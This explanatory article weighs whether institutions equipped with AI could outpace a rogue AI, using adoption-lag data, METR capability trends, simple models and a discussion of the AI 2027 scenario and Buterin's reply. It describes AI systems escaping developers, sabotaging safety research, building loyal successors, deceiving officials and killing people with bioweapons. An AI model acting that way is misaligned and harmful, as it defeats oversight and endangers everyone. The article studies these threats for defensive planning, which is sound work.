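# Adoption lag and whether human institutions equipped with AI can keep pace with autonomous AI

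## The claim that a rogue AI would face people with AI of their own

A common argument in writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is that people could not stop a very capable AI system that acted against their interests, because it would be cleverer than they are. Some writers reply that people would have capable AI systems too. A government, bank or hospital under attack could use AI to find the intrusion, repair its software and plan a response. This reply holds only if organisations get good tools, are allowed to use them, and act on the results before they go out of date.

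A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends against the wishes of the people responsible for it. An aligned AI reliably tries to carry out the wishes of its principals, the people or organisations it works for. A controlled AI may or may not be aligned, and its operators run it under limits and checks meant to keep it useful and safe. People's own AI could be aligned or merely controlled, and this matters because a system that needs constant watching gives them slower and weaker help. An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. An institution is an organisation with lasting rules and roles, such as a ministry, a hospital, an army, a company or a volunteer software project.

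### From chimpanzees to people with tools

Introductions to the subject often start by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans have the upper hand because they are more intelligent, so, the argument goes, a machine more intelligent than humans would have the upper hand over us. A second version concerns how quickly this could happen. Human brains differ little from those of other apes, but human achievements differ enormously, so a small step past human ability might bring an enormous advantage. Both versions put people in the chimpanzees' position, with only their own brains to rely on.

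Katja Grace (2022) disputed this picture in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). She lists gaps in an argument that she takes seriously. She ends by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but says she does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. Her reply to the species comparison has two main steps.

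Grace begins by arguing that human power comes largely from shared knowledge and coordination. She imagines Alice, a genius in the stone age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of the many generations between them, who shared and saved what they found. Bob also lives among people who coordinate far better, with banks and instant messages where Alice had an occasional meeting of tribes. An isolated human-level mind, in Grace's words, achieves a "piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Even the gap between humans and other apes may be partly due to small differences that help with communication, and an AI developer will not necessarily find an equivalent.

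A machine somewhat cleverer than a person is not necessarily cleverer than a society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a scientist renowned for his brilliance. Grace expects a single, somewhat superhuman system to contribute substantially to one research project at most, not to outdo humanity across many.

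This step supports the human side less than it may appear to. AI systems can read much of the shared stock of knowledge, and Grace guesses that they would get more out of it than people do and would also coordinate better. She leaves open what a large set of AI systems could do together. The step does change which questions are worth asking. If power comes through society, it matters whether an AI system can hold a job, own property, make contracts or be heard, and whether its wages go to the system or, as she thinks more likely, to its human owners.

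She then argues that "human level" is a moving target, because an advanced AI system should be compared with people who have the latest AI and other tools. Her example is programs that generate pictures, which were new when she wrote. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 who had these programs. Each advance in AI increases both what the machine can do alone and what a person can do with a machine, so the gap between them may stay modest however much both improve.

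Grace concludes that a smaller gap puts less pressure on society to hand things over to AI systems. Any loss of human control then comes more slowly, which gives other measures time to work, such as subsidies for human involvement and rules that put AI systems at an economic disadvantage. She does not argue that people with tools would be better than AI agents. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, later used a version of Grace's argument against one scenario of AI takeover.

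### Where an agent keeps its advantage

In this discussion, a tool is an AI system that does a task when a person asks and leaves the planning to that person. Grace concedes that an agent has three advantages over a person with such a tool.

There may be no tool as capable as an autonomous AI. If training a system to a high level of ability always produces an agent, people who want that ability will have to accept an agent.

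An agent also has the final goal to guide it at every step, unlike a tool that handles only one part of the job. For example, a security analyst might ask a tool to rank a thousand suspicious logins. The tool may rank them by how unusual they are, when the analyst cares about which ones could let an intruder stop a hospital's ventilators. She can explain this to the tool, but only if she thinks to.

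Another advantage comes from the interface, since someone who multiplies quickly in her head uses the skill more often than someone who has to fetch a calculator. Grace thinks this matters most for quick, unimportant tasks. Mental arithmetic helps with buying cheaper groceries, but it hardly improves a large, one-off financial decision, where finding the calculator takes up very little of the total time. She says the other two advantages may or may not matter much.

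From this she sketches a division of labour in which people with tools would mostly handle large single tasks, such as advanced science, while agents would do much better at rapid interaction with people and in strategic situations that change fast. A struggle with a rogue AI would often be a fast-changing strategic situation. A break-in to a computer network, for example, consists of many small moves and countermoves, and a defender who has to stop and consult a tool at each one is delayed every time. The argument is therefore more reassuring about work done before an attack, such as finding and repairing weak software, than about defence during one.

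Grace's discussion of how much room there is to improve on human performance supports the same conclusion. She observes that in competitive tasks it is always useful to get better, because the aim is to outperform the opponent. Noughts and crosses has a ceiling, since no machine, however clever, can beat a good player. In a contest without such a ceiling, a modest lead may be enough to win, in which case a small gap is not much comfort.

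A reader's comment on Grace's essay puts the objection more bluntly. If an AI is better than a human, then two AIs working together beat a human working with an AI, and in a fast process the human becomes a "third wheel". That is right where a person has to approve each move, but weaker where the person sets the aims and limits and leaves the moves to the machine. Products that work this way are now on general sale. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an always-on agent to paying users. Defenders can therefore use an agent of their own against a rogue one and recover the speed lost to human approval, but they then have to rely on a system whose aims they can't inspect.

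### Distrust slows the defenders too

Grace argues that AI systems have a serious handicap as employees because the employer doesn't know what their goals are. A slightly misaligned system does the job slightly less well. Distrust makes even a perfectly aligned system less attractive, because the employer can't tell it apart from a misaligned one and has to allow for the chance of a bad surprise. Where trustworthiness matters and the AI agent is not hugely better, she expects the work often to go to people using less goal-directed tools. She regards distrust as one force among several, and one that a large enough advantage in performance could outweigh.

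The same distrust can slow the adoption of defensive AI. An agent that repairs an organisation's software must be able to read the code, change it and restart the machines that run it, and a rogue AI would want these same powers. An organisation with good reason to be wary of AI therefore has good reason to hesitate before installing an AI defender, and it may not be able to tell at the time whether hesitating is prudent or a serious mistake. This can be called trust friction, meaning delay or refusal that arises because one party cannot verify that a tool, or the person using it, is safe. It affects suppliers too, because the company that makes a powerful security model cannot easily tell a water company's engineer from a criminal who claims to be one.

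Whether distrust helps or hurts people on balance depends on how the rogue AI would gain power. If it has to win contracts, hold a post or talk people into giving it access, suspicious humans are an obstacle and Grace's point holds. If it breaks into computers, or already runs inside an organisation that trusted it, it needs no further consent, while the defenders still need a good deal of consent from one another. Her essay mostly concerns slow competition for jobs and influence, where distrust helps people much more than it would in a sudden attack.

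### What "continually have access" assumes

The moving-target argument assumes that humans "continually have access" to tool versions of AI capabilities, a condition Grace states in passing. If they do, agents may never gain an overwhelming advantage in the tasks that matter.

The claim that humans would have access to AI depends on which humans are meant and what "access" means. Although almost anyone with an internet connection counts when the subject is art, the humans who matter when a rogue AI attacks a particular reservoir or payroll system are the ones in charge of it, and an excellent tool in someone else's hands may not help them. "Access" can mean that a product exists, that a given organisation may lawfully buy it, or that the organisation's staff have it working and know what to do with the output. The argument requires access in the third sense.

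In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe harm from AI as a chain of events. Developers create a capability, it spreads to users, someone or something uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Society can act on the early links by restricting what developers build and release. It can also adapt, which means reducing the damage while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how they spread. They think society will have to rely more on adaptation as training gets cheaper and the number of developers grows. One of their examples is AI-enhanced cyber defence against attacks on critical infrastructure. In this framework, a capability can spread without anyone having built a defence on it. Bernardi and colleagues write that some adaptation happens spontaneously, but that it usually benefits from deliberate planning and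 effort, both of which take time.

Adoption lag is the time between a tool becoming available and an institution using it effectively. It helps to examine the stages of this lag separately, because they have different causes and different people can shorten them. It also helps to include the time between the tool's creation and its release. For example, a public agency that runs the water supply for a region of two million people might have a small security team that wants an AI agent to watch the computers controlling the pumps, find vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and help repair them.

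1. Release. A developer has a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, before anyone else does. It may spend months testing the model, or decide that the model is too dangerous to sell. During that period the agency can do nothing except use an older one.

2. Permission. The developer may offer the model only to customers it has vetted, or add guardrails, safeguards that make the model refuse certain requests. The agency's engineer asks for an analysis of a piece of attack code and gets a refusal, because a criminal could have typed the same words. She then has to prove who she is and what the request is for. Her own side may have to agree as well, if the law restricts sending data about the water system to an outside company.

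3. Purchase. Procurement is the set of rules and steps by which an institution chooses, contracts for and pays for what it buys. Here the team writes down its requirements, invites bids, and finds that this year's budget has no line for such a thing. A losing bidder complains.

4. Authorisation. Somebody has to decide formally that the system is safe enough to run on the agency's networks and data. The official who signs will answer for it if the agent shuts off a town's water, and gets little credit if the agent prevents an attack that nobody hears about. She asks for documents. While she is reading them the developer replaces the model with a better one, and she has to work out whether the documents still apply.

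5. Integration. The engineers connect the agent to the agency's records, which sit in several incompatible formats, and to pump controllers so old that the manufacturer has closed.

6. Effective use. The staff learn which of the agent's warnings deserve attention, and the director settles whether it may disconnect a machine at three in the morning without waking anyone. If nobody has the authority to act on a warning before Monday, the agency owns a very good tool and is hardly any safer.

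Some of these stages can overlap. Engineers can tidy up the records while lawyers negotiate the contract. Other stages must happen in order, and then the slowest one limits the whole process. If the budget opens in April either way, the agency gains nothing from a model released a month sooner. Attackers' tools also improve while the agency waits, so the same delay does more harm when AI is advancing quickly.

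A rogue AI would skip several of the stages, such as holding tenders and asking officials to authorise its tools. It would still need computers to run on and a way into its target. The stages also have some value to defenders. Authorisation, for example, exists to keep dangerous software off the network, and an agency that dropped it to move faster might let in the threat it was worried about.

### A billion users and a slow institution

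A private person can go through all six stages in an evening. She accepts the terms of service, uses the free version or pays for a subscription, and copies text in and out of a window. No one has to authorise anything. The water agency's engineer may do the same at her desk when she gets a puzzling error message, and in that sense AI reached the agency long ago. But this does not make the pumps any safer. To protect them, the agency has to change who reads the warnings and who may switch off a machine, and decide which older checks it can give up.

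Economists who study the spread of technology draw a related distinction between when a technology arrives somewhere and how intensively people then use it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) lists the usual obstacles to benefiting from an invention. Users need new skills, and supporting infrastructure has to be built, as roads, filling stations and repair shops were for the car. Firms may also have to reorganise their operations or manage them in new ways. The paper notes that even a plainly superior technology can spread slowly where institutions are rigid or incentives favour other choices.

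The best-known measurements of when technologies arrive come from Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). Using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, they estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. Their adoption lag is narrower than the water agency's, running only from the invention of a production method to its first use in a country. Dates of first use are hard to find, so they inferred them with a model. In the model, the first few versions of a technology raise productivity quickly and each further version adds less, so growth in its use follows a curve. They used the shape of that curve in each country's data to estimate how late the country had started. The working version of the paper (Comin and Hobijn 2008) reported a standard deviation of 39 years, nearly as large as the average. Differences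 between technologies explained about half of the variation, and differences between countries explained somewhat less than a fifth.

The 45-year average adoption lag is not a forecast for AI, because it covers poor countries as well as rich ones and steamships as well as computers. Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies had spread faster than older ones. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years, with lags falling steeply over time.

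| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag before a country adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The last row somewhat overstates the trend. Fink and colleagues measured mobile networks by the number of people covered, and a ministry can have coverage for years before it changes how it works.

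AI chatbots have spread faster still, at least among individuals. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and announced in July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users, as CTV News reported. In September 2026 OpenAI put the number at 1.2 billion a week, up from a little over 900 million in February. That probably overstates the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) explained that, under the method OpenAI's researchers described in 2025, someone who has two accounts, or who clears the browser's cookies and comes back, can count more than once, and that there is no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people the total represents. Even if the true number is much lower, ChatGPT has spread very quickly for a product that is four years old.

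The figures for use at work are smaller and harder to interpret. At the same September event, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT Work and Codex, its products for office tasks and programming, had over 35 million weekly users and that 2.5 million businesses used its products, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Thirty-five million is about 3% of the weekly total, but this understates the use of AI at work because many people do their jobs with an ordinary account. The count of businesses could easily overstate it, because a firm where three people draft letters with a chatbot counts as much as a firm that has rebuilt its security around an agent.

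## How a delay in adoption turns into a disadvantage

The illustrative model below estimates roughly how much an organisation loses by adopting AI late, and when the delay becomes dangerous. It rests on simple assumptions, and no study has tested it. It is better for comparing situations than for predicting who would win.

Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every T months, and that an organisation's tools are L months older than the best in existence. Its tools are then weaker than the best by a factor of

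2^(L/T)

Suppose the water agency's staff take 18 months after a model is created to use it well. If capability doubles every seven months, the agency's tools are about 6 times weaker than the best. If it doubles every four months, they are about 23 times weaker, even though the delay is the same. At the four-month pace, another six months of delay would raise the factor to 64, and cutting six months would lower it to 8.

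### What METR's doubling time measures

The best-known estimates of T come from METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models. They measure a model's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. METR gives a model many automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also pays skilled people to attempt most of these tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

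The hours in a two-hour horizon describe how difficult a task is, measured by the time it takes people, not how long a model can work alone. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A model's reliability also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

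In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the estimates in January with a larger set of tasks, including twice as many that take people eight hours or more. The long-run trend stayed the same, but recent progress looked faster. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results. The horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

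| Estimate | Doubling time | Cost of an 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | a factor of about 7 |
| Since 2023, as of January 2026 | 131 days | a factor of about 18 |
| Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | a factor of about 70 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | a factor of 32 |

(METR rounds 196 days up to seven months, which is why the first row shows 7 and the earlier example 6.)

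The differences between the rows come partly from real acceleration and partly from the choice of tasks. On its older task set, METR estimated a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days instead of 89. At that rate, the same delay would leave an adopter behind by a factor of about 33 instead of about 70. METR also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The formula needs only the doubling time, so the larger error in the horizons doesn't affect it. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

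A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relation between task length and difficulty was close to regular, so doublings among today's models are easier to compare with each other than with those of a few years ago.

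It is harder to say whether the current pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* argued that growth of about tenfold a year would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable fraction of developers' spending on computing. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the November figure, so growth had not yet slowed. There is also evidence that progress is accelerating. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Four months is a reasonable value for T at present, but an organisation planning a purchase that will take two years should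 also consider what happens if T falls to two months.

### How much delay resources can buy

Governments, companies and volunteers would probably have far more computers, money and staff than a single rogue AI. Let R be the defenders' resources divided by the rogue AI's. Let m be the advantage of defence, which is 1 when equal efforts cancel out and below 1 when attack is easier. The defenders' strength relative to the rogue AI is then R × m, divided by what they lose through old tools, 2^(L/T). The two sides are level when the result is 1, so the longest delay the defenders can afford is

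T × log2(R × m)

The function log2 counts doublings, so log2 of 8 is 3. If the defenders have a thousand times the attacker's resources and attack is no easier than defence, they are about ten doublings ahead. With T at four months, their tools can be about 40 months old before they lose that lead. If m is 0.01, so that the defenders need a hundred times the attacker's resources to cancel out an attack, the longest delay they can tolerate drops to about 13 months.

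| With R = 1,000 | m = 1 | m = 0.1 | m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 7 months | 70 months | 47 months | 23 months |
| T = 4 months | 40 months | 27 months | 13 months |
| T = 2 months | 20 months | 13 months | 7 months |

In this model, spending more does little to offset a delay, and shortening the delay would usually be cheaper. Doubling the defenders' budget makes up for only one doubling period, or four months when T is four, and making up for another four months requires doubling it again. An institution that has fallen three years behind would need about 500 times the resources to compensate.

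R should also count only the resources that can be used against the attack in time. The world's defenders together might have a thousand times the resources of a rogue AI, while the water agency has a security team of six. If nobody comes to help them in time, R at the pumping station could be 1 or less. If m is also 1 or less, any delay puts the agency at a disadvantage, and if R × m is below 1, the agency needs better tools than the attacker's just to match it.

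### Slow steps that AI does not speed up

A better tool shortens only the part of a job that it does. Suppose that thinking takes up a share p of some process, and AI makes the thinking s times faster. Everything else takes as long as before, so the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors speed up a program. Suppose the water agency needs 60 days to repair a flaw in its pump software. Its engineers spend 30 days understanding the flaw and writing a patch to fix it, then wait 30 days for a night when they can safely stop the pumps. An AI that thinks ten times faster cuts the first part to 3 days and the total to 33, which makes the repair only 1.8 times faster. Even an AI that did the engineers' work instantly could at most double the agency's speed, because the 30-day wait would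 remain as the bottleneck.

The limit can be higher than people expect. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already made AI research about twice as fast without running into a shortage of computing power. Davidson argues that this rules out the strongest versions of a view held by some economists, that better AI researchers would speed up research very little because experiments would still need scarce computing power. By Amdahl's law, a process can become twice as fast only if the part that speeds up took at least half of the original time. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow research down later. AI research is also a favourable case, since most of it takes place on computers that the AI company already controls.

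The same formula applies to adoption itself, where modest administrative savings can matter a great deal when AI is improving fast. Suppose the agency spends half of its 18 months reading and writing documents and the other half waiting for budgets and signatures. AI that makes the paperwork ten times faster cuts the delay to about 10 months. This is again only a 1.8-fold improvement, but with T at four months it reduces the agency's disadvantage from a factor of 23 to a little under 6. If the agency also cut the waiting from nine months to three, the delay would be about four months and the factor about 2.

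A rogue AI has slow steps too. It may have to wait for an employee to open a message, or for a machine to restart so that its code can run. But it doesn't need anyone to approve each move, so p is probably larger for the rogue AI than for the organisation it is attacking.

### A rogue AI can fall behind

The first formula compares the defenders' tools with the best tools in existence, which a rogue AI may not have. If a copy of a model escapes from its developer and runs on other computers, it no longer receives the developer's improvements. Unless it can improve itself, it stays equally capable while developers keep making better models. The formula should therefore use the defenders' lag minus the rogue AI's lag.

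For example, if a copy of the best existing model escapes and the defenders' tools are always 18 months behind the frontier, then with T at four months those tools are 23 times weaker than the escaped copy on the first day. After six months, the difference between the lags has shrunk to 12 months, and the tools are 8 times weaker. After 18 months, the two sides have equally good tools, and after that the defenders are ahead. Because delay helps the defenders in this case, it would be especially valuable to slow the rogue AI down early on, for instance by cutting off computers it has rented or broken into.

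This is reassuring only if the rogue AI can't do irreversible damage in the first months and can't keep itself up to date. Training a much better version of itself would take a lot of computing power, which it would have to steal or pay for. Improving the software around the model, such as the programs that let it keep notes or divide up a job, would take less. It could also download open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own computers. These trail the frontier by months, not years, so a rogue AI that used them well would never have to fall much further behind than that.

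A model could also turn against its developer while still running on the developer's computers. Its lag would be zero, because it could use whatever the developer had just built, including systems that outside defenders could not yet buy. The developer's own staff would also have a short lag, but all other defenders would be behind the model by the full length of their own lag.

### What the formulas leave out

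The resource formula assumes that many weak tools can add up to one strong one. This is roughly true when the work can be divided, as when a thousand mediocre agents each search a different part of a large program for flaws, but it fails when each step depends on the last. METR counts solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. It counts debugging a complex system as a long task, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Following an intruder who keeps changing methods is more like debugging.

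The delay defenders can tolerate shrinks quickly if extra resources bring diminishing returns. Suppose a thousandfold advantage in resources is worth only its square root, about 32-fold. With T at four months and m at 1, the defenders can then tolerate a delay of 20 months instead of 40. With m at 0.01, they can't tolerate any delay and need tools about seven months ahead of the attacker's. Extra resources therefore compensate for older tools much better before an attack than during one.

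A benchmark score is also a poor measure of power. METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six leading models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that AI companies published about their own work. He found that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

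If horizons in real work were always a thirty-third of those on the benchmark, both would double at the same rate, and an 18-month delay would put late adopters just as far behind. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. If that continues, T is longer for real work, and late adopters fall less far behind than the benchmark implies. However, a few months of data from one company is weak evidence for a trend, and Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

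The gap could also affect attackers and defenders differently. Models do best where success is easy to check, as it is with a break-in. Defenders face more questions of judgement, such as whether a strange login justifies shutting down a treatment plant. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful for their research, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Unlike a rogue AI without human helpers, defenders can supply the judgement that models lack, but only at human speed.

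METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives more direct evidence of how much an older model slows people down. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, and it measured people's working time, which doesn't necessarily change in proportion to the time horizon. Still, using the older model nearly doubled the time people needed, which could matter a good deal to someone trying to expel an intruder.

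The formulas' most serious omission may be that an attacker can choose where to strike. They compare total strength, but one unprotected point may be enough to get in. If an organisation has 500 machines and each has a 99% chance of being up to date, independently of the others, the chance that all 500 are up to date is less than 1%. The organisation's security then depends more on the delay at the slowest office on the shared network than on the average delay.

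However, an intruder usually has to do more than break in. Taking control of a water system may require stealing a password, moving between machines and learning how the pumps work, and defenders have a chance to notice each step. If there are ten steps, each with a 20% chance of detection, the intruder gets through unseen only about one time in nine. Organisations can create more chances to detect an intruder by separating their networks and watching them closely, even with fairly old tools.

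### Which quantities someone would have to measure

L is the easiest to measure. An organisation could record the date of each stage, from the model's creation to the first time staff acted on its output. The slowest cases would be more useful than the averages, for the reason just given. For repairs, the corresponding figure is the time from when a flaw is discovered to when the last exposed machine is patched. Large repair programmes have begun to produce some of this data. The same records would give p if they separated working time from waiting time.

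T should be measured on defensive work, because a doubling time for software tasks may not apply to it. Researchers could adapt METR's experiment by giving some security teams a new model, others a model that is six months old, and others one that is 18 months old. They could then set the same attacking agent on each team's test network and compare the damage. Repeating the trial with larger teams and more computing power would show whether resources make up for old tools as much as the formula assumes.

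R for the rogue AI depends on how much computing power it could rent or steal before someone noticed, and its lag depends on how far it could improve with that power. Both are hard to measure before an incident. Developers could test the lag by giving a model limited resources in a sealed environment and measuring how much it improves itself.

The remaining variable, m, may matter most and is probably the hardest to estimate. A tenfold error in m changes the tolerable delay by about 13 months when T is four, enough to reverse the answer for many institutions. The value of m also varies with the kind of attack. Finding a flaw may take the attacker and the defender about the same effort, but the defender then has to repair every copy of the software, while the attacker needs only one unrepaired copy.

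## The AI 2027 scenario and whether everyone else would stand still

The formulas above assume that the defenders' tools, even if old, do what their owners want. In AI 2027, the best-known story of an AI takeover, people have excellent tools that secretly work against them. Writers have since argued over whether people in that position would have a trustworthy alternative.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive. They later added a note clarifying that 2027 was the most likely year in their forecasts, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

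### How people lose control in the story

AI 2027 describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies. Agent-4 has developed goals of its own, and an older model, Agent-3, finds signs of this. Copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when testers add noise to them, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately sabotaging the work. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending, OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control. In the "race" ending, the committee worries about a Chinese rival two months behind and votes 6–4 to carry on.

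Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 gives officials better advice than anyone else can, and they come to depend on it. American commanders let it into the armed forces to keep up with China, where another rogue AI is also arguing for military deployment. By the end of 2028, factories in special economic zones, exempt from the usual rules, are making a million robots a month. The two AIs secretly make a deal. Under a peace treaty in 2029, both countries replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which people believe will look after everyone. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

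The AI waits so long because it needs an economy that can run without people, as co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

In AI 2027, the problem is that institutions adopt rogue AI, not that they are especially slow to adopt AI. Procurement rules delay the Defense Department's work with OpenBrain in 2026, but two years later the department is putting Agent-5 into its weapons programmes as fast as it can. Nearly all the most capable AI comes from two companies whose models are rogue, and nobody else has a system good enough to expose the models' plan or stop their attack.

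Agent-3's warning is also correct and arrives in time, but the committee doesn't act on it because the evidence is circumstantial and the committee expects to lose a lot by stopping. Adopting Agent-3 sooner would not have changed the vote.

### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin objects that the leading AI gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's capabilities stay roughly where they were. He finds this hard to reconcile with the scenario's forecasts that medicine will have cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. His objection is close to Grace's moving-target argument, applied to defence against an attack.

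He disputes the assumption that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond people in every field, could easily dispose of humanity, and he gives three examples. He leaves open whether such AI is dangerous by default. He also sets aside the argument about dates, though he expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and thinks his case gets stronger the longer it takes to arrive.

**Disease.** Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps could clean the air in buildings. With tests running constantly in the background, people could learn within hours that they were infected. Other instruments could sequence viruses in the environment and detect new ones, which ordinary PCR tests cannot do because they detect only known sequences. Buterin guesses that better air would cut transmission fourfold, isolating as soon as people are infected would cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune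 defences of the airways would cut it 1.5-fold. These multiply to 18, and he puts the total reduction at perhaps 10- to 20-fold. He thinks that would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

Measles is a demanding test because one case is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. A tenfold cut in transmission would not be enough, and an eighteenfold cut just about would. The result also depends heavily on how many people and buildings the measures reach. The table below assumes that one measles case would otherwise infect 15 people, the three measures work independently, and each reaches the same share of the population. An outbreak dies out only when the last column is below 1.

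| Share that each measure reaches | Combined cut in transmission | People infected by one case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.8 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.4 |
| 75% | 6-fold | 2.5 |
| 50% | 3-fold | 5.2 |

If the measures cover only half the population, they lose most of their effect, just as speeding up half of a job can at most double its pace. Better equipment would help, and Buterin thinks his figures are far from the theoretical limit. Early detection needs much less coverage. A modest number of instruments in airports and sewers might be enough to stop an attack from working if it depends on going unnoticed for weeks.

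Buterin expects software defenders to have a large advantage over attackers in the long run, though many security experts think perfect security is unattainable and hope only to fix flaws quickly. He argues that if everyone has good bug-finding AI, developers can run it on their code before release and leave attackers with nothing to find. He concedes that some flaws would remain, because human intentions are hard to specify and because companies will still write careless code where security matters little. But he argues that neither reason excuses flaws in systems that people's lives depend on.

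He admits that he is more optimistic than most experts, and part of his evidence is a trend in bug rates taken from an AI-generated survey. His better argument is that AI 2027 assumes a vast workforce of superintelligent copies thinking thousands of times faster than humans, and if they could not write secure code, superintelligence would be weaker than the scenario assumes. That is a fair point about the long run. He also grants that in the short term, an attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug finder would find a great many bugs, so a long adoption lag would still be dangerous.

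To protect people from persuasion by a superintelligent AI, Buterin wants them to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. An existing example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for scams and rumours. The superintelligent persuader would then face a person helped by a slightly less superintelligent analyser. Buterin accepts that giving everybody such an AI within a few years would be very difficult, but suggests that it may be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key staff at some companies. In his experience, many such people already consult several AIs.

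A detector of lies and manipulation might not find much in the *AI 2027* scenario, though. *AI 2027* deliberately avoids assuming that an AI can talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 wins officials over through ordinary lobbying and very good advice, most of it true. A useful detector would have to notice which options Agent-5 never mentioned, which requires nearly as much understanding of the problem as Agent-5 has.

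### Whether the lamps and filters would go up in time

Buterin agrees that many of these measures look unrealistic to deploy soon in the present-day world, where, he writes, people are "slow and lazy" and large parts of government still run on paper. But he argues that *AI 2027* describes a different world. If the strongest AI there can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

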